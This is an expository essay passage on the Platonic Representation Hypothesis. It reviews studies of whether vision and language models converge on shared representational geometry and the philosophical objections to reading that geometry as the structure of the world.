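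Logic puzzles are also a favourable case, because a model can work out the answer afresh each time. *Controlled Reformulation Testing* found that just switching a sentence to the passive voice had little effect on most models. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which covers factual questions as well as mathematics, found that simple rewording mattered more. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, paraphrasing the questions often switched individual answers between right and wrong, and in the worst cases the mismatch exceeded 23%. Average accuracy barely changed, because new errors and new correct answers cancelled out.

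### Faulty concepts or unreliable recall?

Inconsistent answers do not always mean that a model's concept is incoherent, because context sometimes changes what counts as a good answer. A tomato is a fruit in a botany textbook and a vegetable in a cookbook, so a model that classifies it differently in the two settings is following ordinary usage. Context does not explain inconsistent answers to paraphrases that keep the meaning and setting the same.

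For those cases, a more plausible defence is that the model has the knowledge but fails to use it when the question is worded in certain ways. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) takes this view of models that answer a question correctly and then fail on a paraphrase, though it concedes that it is inherently hard to tell whether a model "knows" a fact. *Same Question, Different Answers* offers some support, since it found that having a model paraphrase the question itself recovered part of the lost accuracy. But this could also happen if the model's concept is fractured and the new wording activates a better piece of it.

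The two explanations predict different results when researchers intervene. If the model has one sound concept but recalls it unreliably, the right representation should still be present when the model answers wrongly, and strengthening that representation should correct the answer. Beckmann and colleagues found this pattern in many of the random-walk model's errors. They could check their work against a complete list of Manhattan's intersections, but no such list exists for the parts of a concept like "slant rhyme" or "sunk cost".

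An easier test would be to teach a model something new. Researchers could invent a verse form with thirteen lines, train a model on its definition alone, and then ask the model to recognise, write and correct poems in that form. They could later change the definition to fifteen lines, again without showing the model any poems. If the model used one concept throughout, its performance on all three tasks should change with the definition. If it learned to recite the new definition but kept writing thirteen-line poems, its knowledge of the definition would be separate from its ability to write the form, whereas a person would use one concept for both.

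## Do separately trained models arrive at the same structure?

A model's concepts can be consistent with each other without matching those of any other model. Step 2 of the argument is that separately trained models do match. If they do, the geometry is less likely to be an accident of one training run. As with the four newspapers, though, agreement would not show that the geometry is right.

To compare two models, researchers run the same items through both and check whether the items whose vectors are close together in one are also close together in the other. They can't compare the vectors number by number, because the 17th number in one model's vector for "dog" doesn't correspond to the 17th number in the other's, and the two vectors may differ in length.

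### The evidence from 2024

The main hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects on a wall. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compares pictures and sentences to those shadows, and proposes that models trained on either come to represent the world that produced them.

Earlier experiments had hinted at this. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) used a simple trained connector to join the first layers of one image model to the last layers of another. The hybrid still worked well, although the two models had learned from different collections of photographs. Moschella and colleagues (2022) got a text encoder trained on English to work with a decoder trained on French, without training a connector.

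Huh and colleagues added two comparisons of their own. In the first, they took 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and data, and grouped them by how well they did on a standard collection of image tasks. Within each group, they measured how similarly the models arranged a set of photographs of places. The more tasks a group's models solved, the more similar their arrangements were.

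The second comparison is a harder test because it compares language models trained only on text with vision models. The team took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If the geometries match, images that a vision model places close together should have captions that a language model places close together. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, and better vision models shared more neighbours with the language models. On another set of images, more detailed captions also increased the overlap.

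The agreement rose with capability but reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which means that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain, and most of the later dispute is about that question.

### Why models might converge

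Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is that the more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. A model that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness, but one that must also recognise animals, read signs and judge distances has far fewer workable options. Predicting text from every kind of source involves a very large number of tasks.

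The second cause is capacity. If one representation is best for the usual training objectives, a large model is more likely to get close to it, whereas small models end up with different, worse ones. The third is that training tends to find simple solutions. A large model could fit its data in countless ways, but this tendency should keep large models from learning very different representations.

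The capacity argument assumes that there is one best representation, but the orbit models learned two different ones, and the trained skull network used a more complicated arrangement than necessary. However, those models were small and had narrow tasks, and Huh and colleagues apply their argument only to models that must perform well on many tasks.

They also suggest that some of the similarity between models may come from developers making similar choices. AI developers often aim for systems that reason as people do, and they favour designs that suit the available hardware.

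### Translating between models without a dictionary

Suppose someone has two maps of the same coastline, neither with place names. They can turn one map until its outline fits the other, and then they know which points correspond. If the vectors in two models form the same shape, it should be possible to line them up in the same way, without knowing beforehand which vectors correspond.

Jha and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings (vectors that stand for whole pieces of text) from one model's space to another's without such paired examples. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) classes this with methods that use cycle consistency, which requires that a vector translated into the other space and back ends up where it started. This requirement isn't enough alone, because a translator could scramble every vector on the way out and unscramble it on the way back.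 The translated vectors must also be distributed like the second model's own. If a translator meets both conditions and also gets the meanings right, the two spaces must share a good deal of geometric structure.

Koepke and colleagues object that results of this kind come from restricted settings and do not scale to real collections of images and text. Their example is a study that matched images with words on datasets of 100 categories. The objection is weaker for translation between two text models, which were usually trained on much of the same material.

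### Two measures of similarity

Huh and colleagues' main measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, they find its *k* nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, count how many appear in both lists, and divide by *k*. They then average the result over all *n* items.

The table shows an invented example with six captioned pictures and *k* = 2.

| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Shared |
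|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| wolf | dog, cat | dog, moon | 1 |
| cat | dog, wolf | dog, orange | 1 |
| moon | orange, lemon | wolf, dog | 0 |
| orange | lemon, moon | lemon, cat | 1 |
| lemon | orange, moon | orange, cat | 1 |

The vision model puts the moon with the two fruits because all three are round. The language model puts it with the wolf and the dog because they howl at it in stories. The two models share 6 of 12 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.5.

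That overlap is only slightly better than chance. If the language model picked two of the other five items at random, each pick would have a 2 in 5 chance of being on the vision model's list, so the expected overlap would be *k*/(*n* − 1) = 2/5 = 0.4.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses much more information. For each model, one subtracts the average vector from every item's vector and then computes the inner product of every pair of items. This gives each model an *n*-by-*n* table of similarities, whatever the length of its vectors. If K and L are the two tables, then

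CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all the cells. The score is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.

Researchers call overlap a local measure because it depends only on which items are closest, and CKA a global one because it depends on how similar every pair is, including pairs that are far apart. If three items lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from "dog" in one model and at 1, 4 and 9 in another, in the same order, then "dog" has the same *k* nearest neighbours in both for any *k*, but CKA can still be lower because the distances differ.

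### Larger models score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Both greater width (the length of the models' vectors) and greater depth (the number of layers) can raise the scores.

Vector length matters because of the diagonal of the similarity table, where each item is compared with itself. When vectors are long and items few, the inner products between unrelated items are much smaller than an item's inner product with itself. Both models' tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike whether or not the models are related. The chance level of CKA is of order *d*/*n*, where *d* is the vector length and *n* is the number of items. When *d* equals *n*, random vectors give a CKA near 0.5.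 In the comparison of language and vision models, *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8.

This hardly affects neighbour overlap, because its chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1) doesn't depend on the length of the vectors. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, the chance level is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01, so the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported is about 16 times the chance level.

The problem with depth affects both measures. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 give 768 pairs, and the best of 768 chance results will be higher than the best of 50. Gröger and colleagues simulated layers of pure noise and found that the best CKA score rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

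To correct for both effects, they shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that unrelated models would exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or 0 if the score is below the threshold. Perfect similarity still scores 1.

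The calibration was applied to 204 pairs, each consisting of a language model and a vision model, using the same 1,024 images and captions. It reduced the correlation between CKA, a global measure of similarity, and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. The models did not agree on exact distances, even between nearby items.

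Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. In this version, models converge on which items are neighbours. This is a weaker claim, because models can share neighbours without having identical geometries.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It suggests that models agree on which attributes an object has but differ in how much weight they give each attribute and in the directions that encode it. For example, two models may both represent a wolf as a furry, four-legged predator, which is enough to put it near the dog. But if one model gives more weight to danger, its distances from the wolf to everything else will differ from the other model's.

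Agreement between separately trained models was higher for common English words than for rare ones, and the pattern suggested that noise shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, as it does in ordinary statistical estimates. The models therefore agree least where text about a subject is scarce, which is also where a model most has to rely on the rest of its knowledge.

### What happens with 15 million pictures

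An item's nearest neighbour in a small collection may not be very similar to it. If only one other picture shows a car, it may be the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car in both models because no other picture is closer. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model and a caption that names the same make in the language model. Both results are sensible, but the two models no longer match.

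Koepke and colleagues tested how much this matters. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as starting points but searched for neighbours among a million Wikipedia items, and then among 15 million images and captions from the web. With *k* = 10, the overlap between a vision model, DINOv2, and a language model, OpenLLaMA, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

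A score of 0.008 is still more than ten thousand times the chance level for a collection of that size. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score above chance isn't evidence of convergence when about 99% of the neighbours differ. Two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections, so a larger collection does not by itself push the score to near zero.

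The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when *k* was held at 1% of the collection's size. For 15 million items, that means 150,000 neighbours each. Groups that large can overlap when models share only broad categories, such as vehicles or birds. The original test also used about 1%, with ten neighbours out of 1,024 items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement that survived Gröger's calibration was also coarse.

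Whether alignment rose with capability also depended on the level of detail. With a million items, stronger language models no longer agreed better with the vision model at *k* = 10, but they did when *k* was 1% of the collection. The team then ran the original 1,024-item test on 55 language models, including recent ones. On two measures of capability close to text prediction, the newer models partly continued the old trend. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the old trend line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than their average alignment would have. Most of this analysis held the vision model fixed, and the levelling-off appeared with every size of DINOv2. The result might be different if the language and vision models improved together.

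Short captions could also limit the agreement, since a language model can't represent details that its caption leaves out. To test this, the team wrote captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with the help of Google's Gemini. They then ranked all pairs of photographs by distance in each model and correlated the rankings between models. The correlation between pairs of vision models was about 0.82 to 0.95. Longer captions improved the agreement between vision and language models, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words, at only 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. Short captions therefore explain only part of the gap.

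Koepke and colleagues sum this up as agreement on coarse structure and disagreement on fine detail, but their ImageNet figures don't fit that summary perfectly. Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, agreement between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the level among vision models. Between category averages, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the weakest pair of vision models. By this measure, relative agreement is about as high within categories as between them. The nearest-neighbour test gives stronger evidence that agreement weakens at fine detail.

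These results also give some support to step 2, which is about language models. When six language models from different families were given the captions, their rankings of distances within a category correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Language models thus seem to agree with one another far more closely than they agree with vision models. But this agreement is also the least surprising, because the models were trained on much of the same internet text.

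### Shared links, different distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores exact distances with global measures that use them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these measures differ in two ways, so the trend may have disappeared from the global measures either because they cover the whole space or because they require distances to match.

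To separate these, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree. This is the shortest set of links that joins all the items, like the shortest road network that connects every town. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, this score rose with model capability much as neighbour overlap did. Across the 204 pairs of models, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

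The team then made both measures sensitive to distance. A shared link counted fully only if it had the same length in both models, after adjusting for overall scale. A setting controlled how quickly its weight fell as the lengths diverged. The neighbour score kept 86% of its original value at a lenient setting, 39% at a stricter one and 6% at the next. The tree score kept 83%, 35% and 5% at the same settings.

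The score had to fall, because a stricter test can only lower it. At the setting that left 39%, a link whose length differs by 10% between the models gets a weight of about 0.39, so the result is what we would see if every shared link differed by about 10%. Whether that is a small difference depends on how much distances vary overall, and in spaces with many dimensions they often vary little. The more informative result is that agreement rose less with capability as the test became stricter. More capable models agreed more on which items belong together, but their agreement on how far apart those items are improved much less.

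You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations at both the local and the global scale, and much less on distances.

### A reply to all of them

Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the conflict arises largely because the studies apply criteria of different strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Agreement on all distances is stronger than agreement on their order, which is stronger than agreement on each item's ten nearest neighbours. Some criteria cannot be ranked this way, because two models can have the same neighbours but different spanning trees, or the reverse. The criteria therefore form a branching order, which mathematicians call a lattice.

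On this view, the Platonic hypothesis is at the top of the lattice, because the idealised learners in its proof agree on all distances. Its main evidence, neighbour overlap, is near the bottom. Shi and colleagues then re-examine each of the later studies.

Their main objection to Gröger's result is that the calibration can subtract too much from the score of the best pair of layers. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, because it depends on how many directions the items really vary in as well as on the length of the vectors. Suppose the best score, 0.30, comes from a pair of layers with a chance level of 0.05, while another pair has a chance level of 0.25. The shuffled data will usually score highest at that other pair, so the calibration subtracts about 0.25 from the best score, even though chance accounts for only 0.05 of it. If the highest chance level grows faster with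 model size than the best score does, calibration can erase or even reverse a real trend.

They tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with the vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
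| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the highest chance level. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that whether models converge globally remains an open question.

The question is still open because their own results are fragile. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically reliable trend. They also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the best, but it reversed to −0.88. Using the wrong chance level for the best pair therefore can't be the whole explanation.

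Huh and colleagues had trimmed extreme values from the vectors before comparing them, and this also affected the results. Without trimming, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. This is only one model family at one depth, but it affects the measure that had held up under every earlier correction.

Shi and colleagues also replicated Koepke's falling overlap, using collections of 256 to 16,384 images. They attribute at least part of the fall to the change of scale, since an image's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues say much the same about their own test, so the two groups disagree mainly about what to infer from the fall. Each doubling of the collection cut the overlap between vision and language models by about a third, and the overlap between different vision models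 by about 14%. It cut the overlap between copies of one small language model trained from different random starts by less than 1%. Models that share fine detail can evidently keep their overlap as the collection grows, which supports Koepke's reading of the fall.

The reply to You and colleagues is more damaging. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the model pairs that Shi and colleagues studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the two models' trees shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats a local one. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance, but the team could not establish that the match improves with model size.

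Shi and colleagues tested whether vision and language models agree on the order of all distances and differ only in how they stretch them, as with 1, 2, 3 and 1, 4, 9. They looked for a stretching rule that would turn one model's distances into the other's. Beyond a simple change of scale and offset, the best rule explained about 0.1% of the mismatch or less, so the models they compared arrange some things differently.

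### Where the dispute stands

None of these studies disputes that vision and language models share far more neighbours than chance would produce, or that their broad groupings match. This is striking, given how different their training data is. But none has shown that distances match closely across the models, which the full Platonic claim requires.

Researchers disagree about whether the geometry as a whole becomes more similar as models improve. Gröger and colleagues find little evidence that it does. You and colleagues find increasing similarity in links but much less in distances, and Shi and colleagues think the calibration may have hidden the increase. It is also unclear whether agreement on neighbours will keep rising with capability, because recent language models have levelled off on some tests. Larger collections, layers chosen in advance and vision models that improve alongside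 the language models would help settle both questions.

Step 2 is therefore well supported for coarse structure and, among language models, probably for much of the detail. Coarse structure alone gives little support to the later steps. For example, two models may both group battles together and treaties together, while neither has a geometry fine enough to distinguish a text that dates a battle correctly from one that gives the wrong year.

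## Does a shared structure have to be the structure of the world?

Even if all large models had exactly the same geometry, step 3 of the argument would still need a reason to think that this geometry is the world's. Huh and colleagues offer one by proving that, in an idealised world, any two kinds of observation lead to the same geometry, and that this geometry is a statistic of that world itself.

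### The proof

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* models the world as a sequence of separate events, such as fog, a foghorn and a ship docking. A camera turns each event into a photograph, and a writer turns it into a sentence. The paper's proof assumes that the same event always gives the same photograph and the same sentence, and that no two events share a photograph or a sentence.

The learner in the proof is contrastive, meaning that it learns to tell two kinds of pairs apart. Positive pairs are photographs from moments close together in time, and negative pairs are random draws from the whole collection. The learner gives each photograph a vector and scores a pair by the inner product of the two vectors. Training pushes the score towards the log odds that the pair is positive. Those odds depend on how much more often the two photographs turn up together than chance predicts, which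 is what pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures. With enough data and a good enough learner,

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c

where f(a) is the vector for photograph a and the angled brackets stand for the inner product. The training method alone would allow an offset that varies with a. But swapping a and b changes neither the inner product nor the PMI, so c must be the same for every pair.

Under the one-to-one assumption, if fog and the foghorn make up 3% of all nearby pairs of events, their photographs make up 3% of nearby pairs of photographs, and their sentences 3% of nearby pairs of sentences. The PMI is therefore the same for events, photographs and sentences. A model trained on photographs and a model trained on sentences both end up with inner products equal to the PMI of the events, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which pairs are most similar.

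Huh and colleagues tried this on colours. They built one arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in a collection of small photographs, and took others from language models. All of them roughly matched the arrangement people perceive.

### What text does to the one-to-one mapping

Several of the proof's assumptions are idealisations that may not matter much. The proof assumes a model that classifies pairs, whereas a language model predicts the next token, but Huh and colleagues cite work in which predictive models also learn co-occurrence relations. The proof also assumes that the world is "smooth enough", because not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products.

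Even in the ideal case, a PMI table records which events occur close together but not which comes first, so the table would be the same if thunder came before lightning. Real language models do learn about order, but the proof doesn't cover this.

The one-to-one mapping is a much bigger problem, because writers omit some events, repeat others and invent some. Suppose that in some town it rains on 200 days out of 1,000, and the buses run late on 100 days, 20 of them rainy. The buses are late on a tenth of rainy days and a tenth of dry days, so rain and lateness are unrelated and their PMI is 0. The local newspaper reports rain every time. It reports late buses on all 20 rainy days, because it can print a photo of people queuing in the rain, but on only 20 of the 80 dry days. In the newspaper, rain appears on 200 days, late buses on 40, and both on 20. By chance, both would appear on 8 days,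 so the ratio of actual to expected days is 2.5 and the PMI is 0.92.

Every sentence in this newspaper is true, but a model trained on it would learn to associate rain with late buses, and so would a model trained on a rival newspaper with the same reporting habits.

Repetition also distorts the counts. The Titanic hit an iceberg once, in 1912, but a great many books and films have been made about it, so text describes collisions between ships and icebergs far more often than they happen.

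*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* uses dragons, which don't exist, as an example of shared structure that comes from invention. The word "dragon" is close to the words for serpents and monsters in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters too. Ramidi and Scharp, who wrote the paper, argue that the proof cannot describe such a case, because every observation in it is of an event.

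Huh and colleagues have a possible answer. They allow an event to be any variable that indexes observations, even if it has no further physical meaning, so a story about a dragon could count as an observation of a "dragon event". But "reality" would then mean whatever process produced the texts and pictures, and a model that had learned every error in its training data would represent that reality perfectly.

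"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" offers its proof as one concrete candidate for what models converge on. According to the paper, the proof holds strictly only for one-to-one observations, not for ones that lose information or involve chance. The paper notes that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to see how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech. It suggests a weaker version, in which models can align only as far as their capacity and the information shared by their two kinds of data allow.

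Their prediction that hallucinations will decline with scale also depends on future training data being "sufficiently lossless and diverse". They expect larger models to reflect the data's biases more accurately, but this would not remove the biases. In the bus example, a better learner would estimate the false association more precisely.

### Right distances, wrong labels

Even if text were a perfect record, the geometry alone wouldn't determine which vector belongs to which event. The proof works for any one-to-one mapping, including a scrambled one. If a faulty camera stored a picture of sunshine whenever there was fog, and a picture of fog whenever the sun shone, the learner would learn a geometry of exactly the same shape.

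The same thing can happen to a map. Four cities stand at the corners of a square with 100 km sides. Clockwise from the north-west, they are Ashby, Brill, Corley and Denham. A printer accidentally turns the labels a quarter-turn clockwise, so that Ashby appears in the north-east, Brill in the south-east, and so on. All six distances on the map are still correct, at 100 km for neighbouring cities and 141 km for opposite ones. But every city is at the wrong corner, and every compass bearing is wrong. For example, the map shows Brill due south of Ashby, when it is actually due east.

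If one model had learned the correct map and another the misprinted one, they would score as perfectly similar on both neighbour overlap and centered kernel alignment. Rotating a map changes neither score, so the scores cannot show which model has the cities in the right places.

*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) proves something similar for text. If we swap words consistently throughout a text, along with the matching rows in a model's input and output tables, the model gives the new text exactly the same probability as the original. A model could therefore learn to predict text with "north" and "south" exchanged throughout just as well as ordinary text, and the training loss would not reveal the exchange.

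### Newman's objection

Philosophers of science have argued about structure and truth for about a century. Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. Some successful theories were about things that don't exist, which is a problem for that view. One example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), is the theory that light travels through an elastic ether. Structural realists reply that the structure of the ether theory survived in later physics, and that structure is what successful theories get right.

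Bertrand Russell held a strong version of this view in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He wrote that we can know only the structure of the things we don't perceive. The mathematician Max Newman objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would leave us knowing almost nothing about them.

Newman first defines two systems as having the same structure if one can match their members one to one so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. His example is a group of people and a diagram with a dot for each person and a line joining the dots of any two who are acquainted.

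Some relation arranges any four things in a ring. Four people who each know exactly two of the others form a ring, but so do any four teacups if we list the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1 and call that list a relation. In general, any collection can have any structure that the number of its members allows. So if we say that the world has a certain structure under some relation, without specifying the relation, we have said only how many things the world contains.

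Newman argues that excluding relations that are mere lists doesn't help, because once the things have names, one can easily find other relations that serve the same purpose, such as "denoted by letters of different alphabets". He also rejects counting only important relations. We would have to compare the importance of relations when all we know about them is which things they connect, and he sees no possible criterion for that. His own remedy is to accept that we know at least one relation directly, such as closeness in space and time. This rescues the claim about structure but requires admitting that we know something besides structure.

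Russell conceded the point in a letter of April 1928, admitting that his statements were "either false or trivial" (reprinted in Grattan-Guinness 2012, *Logic, Topology and Physics*). He added that he had always assumed the physical world is continuous in space and time with what we perceive. In 1948 he based the order of space-time on relations people know from experience, such as two touches being next to each other on the skin.

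Philosophers still disagree about how much the objection proves. According to *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, it makes structural knowledge trivial only if that knowledge leaves all the relations unspecified. Knowing the actual pattern of relations is not trivial, even if one doesn't know which objects stand in them. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), a blog post, cautions that not every structural version of a theory is merely a claim about how many objects exist, because such a theory also has to fit what people observe. Other structuralists add that the relations must hold by physical necessity. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this still requires a distinction between natural properties and made-up ones.

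Newman's objection doesn't make the measurements of convergence trivial, because researchers specify the relation, similarity between vectors, and know which caption belongs to which picture. The scores could therefore have come out at chance. The objection applies to the step from the models to the world. If step 3 says only that some relation in the world has the same structure as the models, it is true of any world with enough things in it. Huh and colleagues avoid this by naming the relation, which is events occurring close together. This gives their claim content, but it also means the claim can be false, as it would be for rain and buses.

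### Horses, and cows at dusk

A similar problem arises for a single representation. Suppose a model has an internal state that becomes active when the model receives a picture of a horse, and also when it receives a picture of a cow at dusk. It seems natural to say that the state represents horses and the model is wrong about the cow, but one could also say that the state represents horses-or-cows-at-dusk and the model is right both times. If a state represents whatever activates it, the model can never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

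*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises this problem as an objection to the Platonic hypothesis. Similarity measures record only how representations vary with their inputs. Two models that both treat cows at dusk as horses will score as similar, whichever description of the state is correct. A high score can therefore show that the models organise their inputs in the same way, but not what either model represents.

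The paper also cites Gröger and colleagues as a sign that the worry has practical consequences. That inference seems weak, because their correction deals with models that look similar by chance, whereas the disjunction problem would remain even if the similarity were perfect.

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed an influential reply to Fodor, which holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If an animal's horse detector evolved to find horses, its response to a cow is an error. AI models did not evolve, but Nicholas Shea argues that a state can also acquire a function through learning, if it reliably helps the system succeed. Researchers would then need to study what a state does inside the model to find out what it represents, as Beckmann and colleagues did when they edited the taxi's position in the Manhattan route model.

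This appeal to function does make error possible, but for a language model trained to predict the next token, the standard of correctness is the text. If the farm diaries in the training data regularly call cows at dusk "horses", a state that makes the model write "horse" in those places is performing its function. Post-training could bring that standard closer to the world by rewarding correct answers, at least where the people who give the rewards know what is correct.

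### Reality or human practice?

*Reality and Practice*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics of the proof but rejects the Platonic conclusion. It argues that the mathematics concerns only relations. Researchers compare models by how similar items are to one another within each model, and the proof leads to a co-occurrence statistic of whatever process generated the data, without requiring an ideal reality behind that process.

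The paper proposes a different reading, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. On this reading, categories are useful ways of compressing experience. The members of a category resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family, without all sharing one essential feature. Pictures and words match because people use them together, under the same physical constraints. The shared geometry therefore reflects how people used them at a particular time, and that use keeps changing.

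Pluto is a good test of the difference because astronomers stopped classifying it as a planet in 2006. Pluto itself did not change, but writing about it did, so its representation should be further from Neptune's in models trained on later text. We would expect this shift if the geometry follows human practice. A Platonist can also explain it by counting the astronomers' vote as an event in the world, but that stretches the meaning of "reality", as the dragon event did.

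*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models of every kind converge towards the structure of language itself. It argues that this claim has the advantage of being testable, because researchers can measure a language model's representations but cannot observe the statistical structure of reality. Still, even if vision models did move towards language models, they might do so because language describes the visible world well.

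*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* distinguishes the claim that the shared structure is accurate from the claim that it captures reality at its most fundamental level. Step 3 of Kelly's argument depends only on the first claim, not on the full Platonic one. A map of parish boundaries can be accurate even though people invented parishes. Kelly's argument would likewise be unaffected if concepts such as "planet" turned out to be partly human conventions.

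### What ties the labels down

The best reply to the relabelling problem is that a square is unusually symmetrical. There are 24 ways to assign four names to its corners, and eight of them keep all the distances right. If we add a fifth city, Elstow, 30 km north of Ashby, it is a different distance from each of the other four, so only the correct assignment fits. A language has tens of thousands of words, and its structure may leave very few ways of relabelling them.

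*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* reviews several experiments that support this. In one, by Aho and colleagues, a simulated learner had to match two new words with two new pictures by comparing their relations to concepts it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. Schnaus and colleagues matched the ten categories of a dataset with their names without any paired examples, and reached up to 100% accuracy even though there are 3.6 million possible assignments. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) proves a related result for text. If someone replaces every symbol according to a secret code, a model can gradually work out the code from how the symbols are arranged.

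A codebreaker, though, has to know what ordinary text looks like, and matching words to pictures requires pictures. In both cases, structure determines the labels only by comparison with something already known. The match also has to be fairly exact. You et al. found that distances converge much less than links do, so swapping two close neighbours, such as "horse" and "donkey", might barely worsen the fit.

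People attached words to things long before anyone trained a model, and this supplies the rest of the answer. Ramidi and Scharp quote Anders Søgaard's explanation that we use words such as "mountain" and "trail" together because we come across mountains and trails together. Patterns in what people experience cause patterns in what they write. This causal link provides the known relation that Newman asked for, and it resembles Russell's own answer to him. It also makes the exchange of "north" and "south" much less puzzling. If everyone had always used the two words the other way round, "north" would mean south, and nobody would be mistaken.

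This account of how a model's words can be about the world seems convincing, but a claim can be about the world and still be false. Ramidi and Scharp take no position on whether the shared structure is accurate. The misprinted map is wrong precisely because "Ashby" is the name of a real city. The newspaper's words also refer to real rain and buses, but a model trained on it would still connect the two wrongly. Someone would have to compare the newspaper with the bus company's records to discover the mistake.

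## When does agreement make a claim more likely to be true?

Often there are no records to check a claim against, so people rely on agreement. Kelly's argument relies on agreement among the sources in a model's training text, while someone who asks five models the same question and trusts their shared answer relies on agreement among models. Both cases involve several sources that support the same claim, so the same rule applies to both.

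### The witness rule

Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no. Each of *n* witnesses answers correctly with probability *r*, whichever answer is right. Their mistakes are independent, which means that for someone who already knew the truth, hearing one witness would be no help in predicting the next. If all *n* witnesses say yes, then

posterior odds = prior odds × (*r* / (1 − *r*))ⁿ

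The prior odds are the odds that yes is right before anyone speaks, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Each witness who says yes multiplies the odds by *r*/(1 − *r*), because a witness is that many times more likely to say yes when yes is right than when it is wrong.

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each witness is right 60% of the time. If one witness supports the claim, its probability rises to 60%. If ten independent witnesses support it, its probability rises to about 98%, because each one multiplies the odds by 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58. If all ten copied one source, they count as one witness, and the probability is still 60%.

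When *r* is 0.5, the factor is 1, so no number of witnesses changes the odds. Below 0.5, agreement counts against the claim. If ten independent witnesses are each right 40% of the time and all say yes, the probability that the answer is yes falls from 50% to under 2%.

When advisers disagree, each no cancels a yes, so only the margin matters. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) consider 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority has a 94% chance of being right. If the vote turns out to be 8–6, the chance is about 84%, the same as if only two advisers had voted and both agreed.

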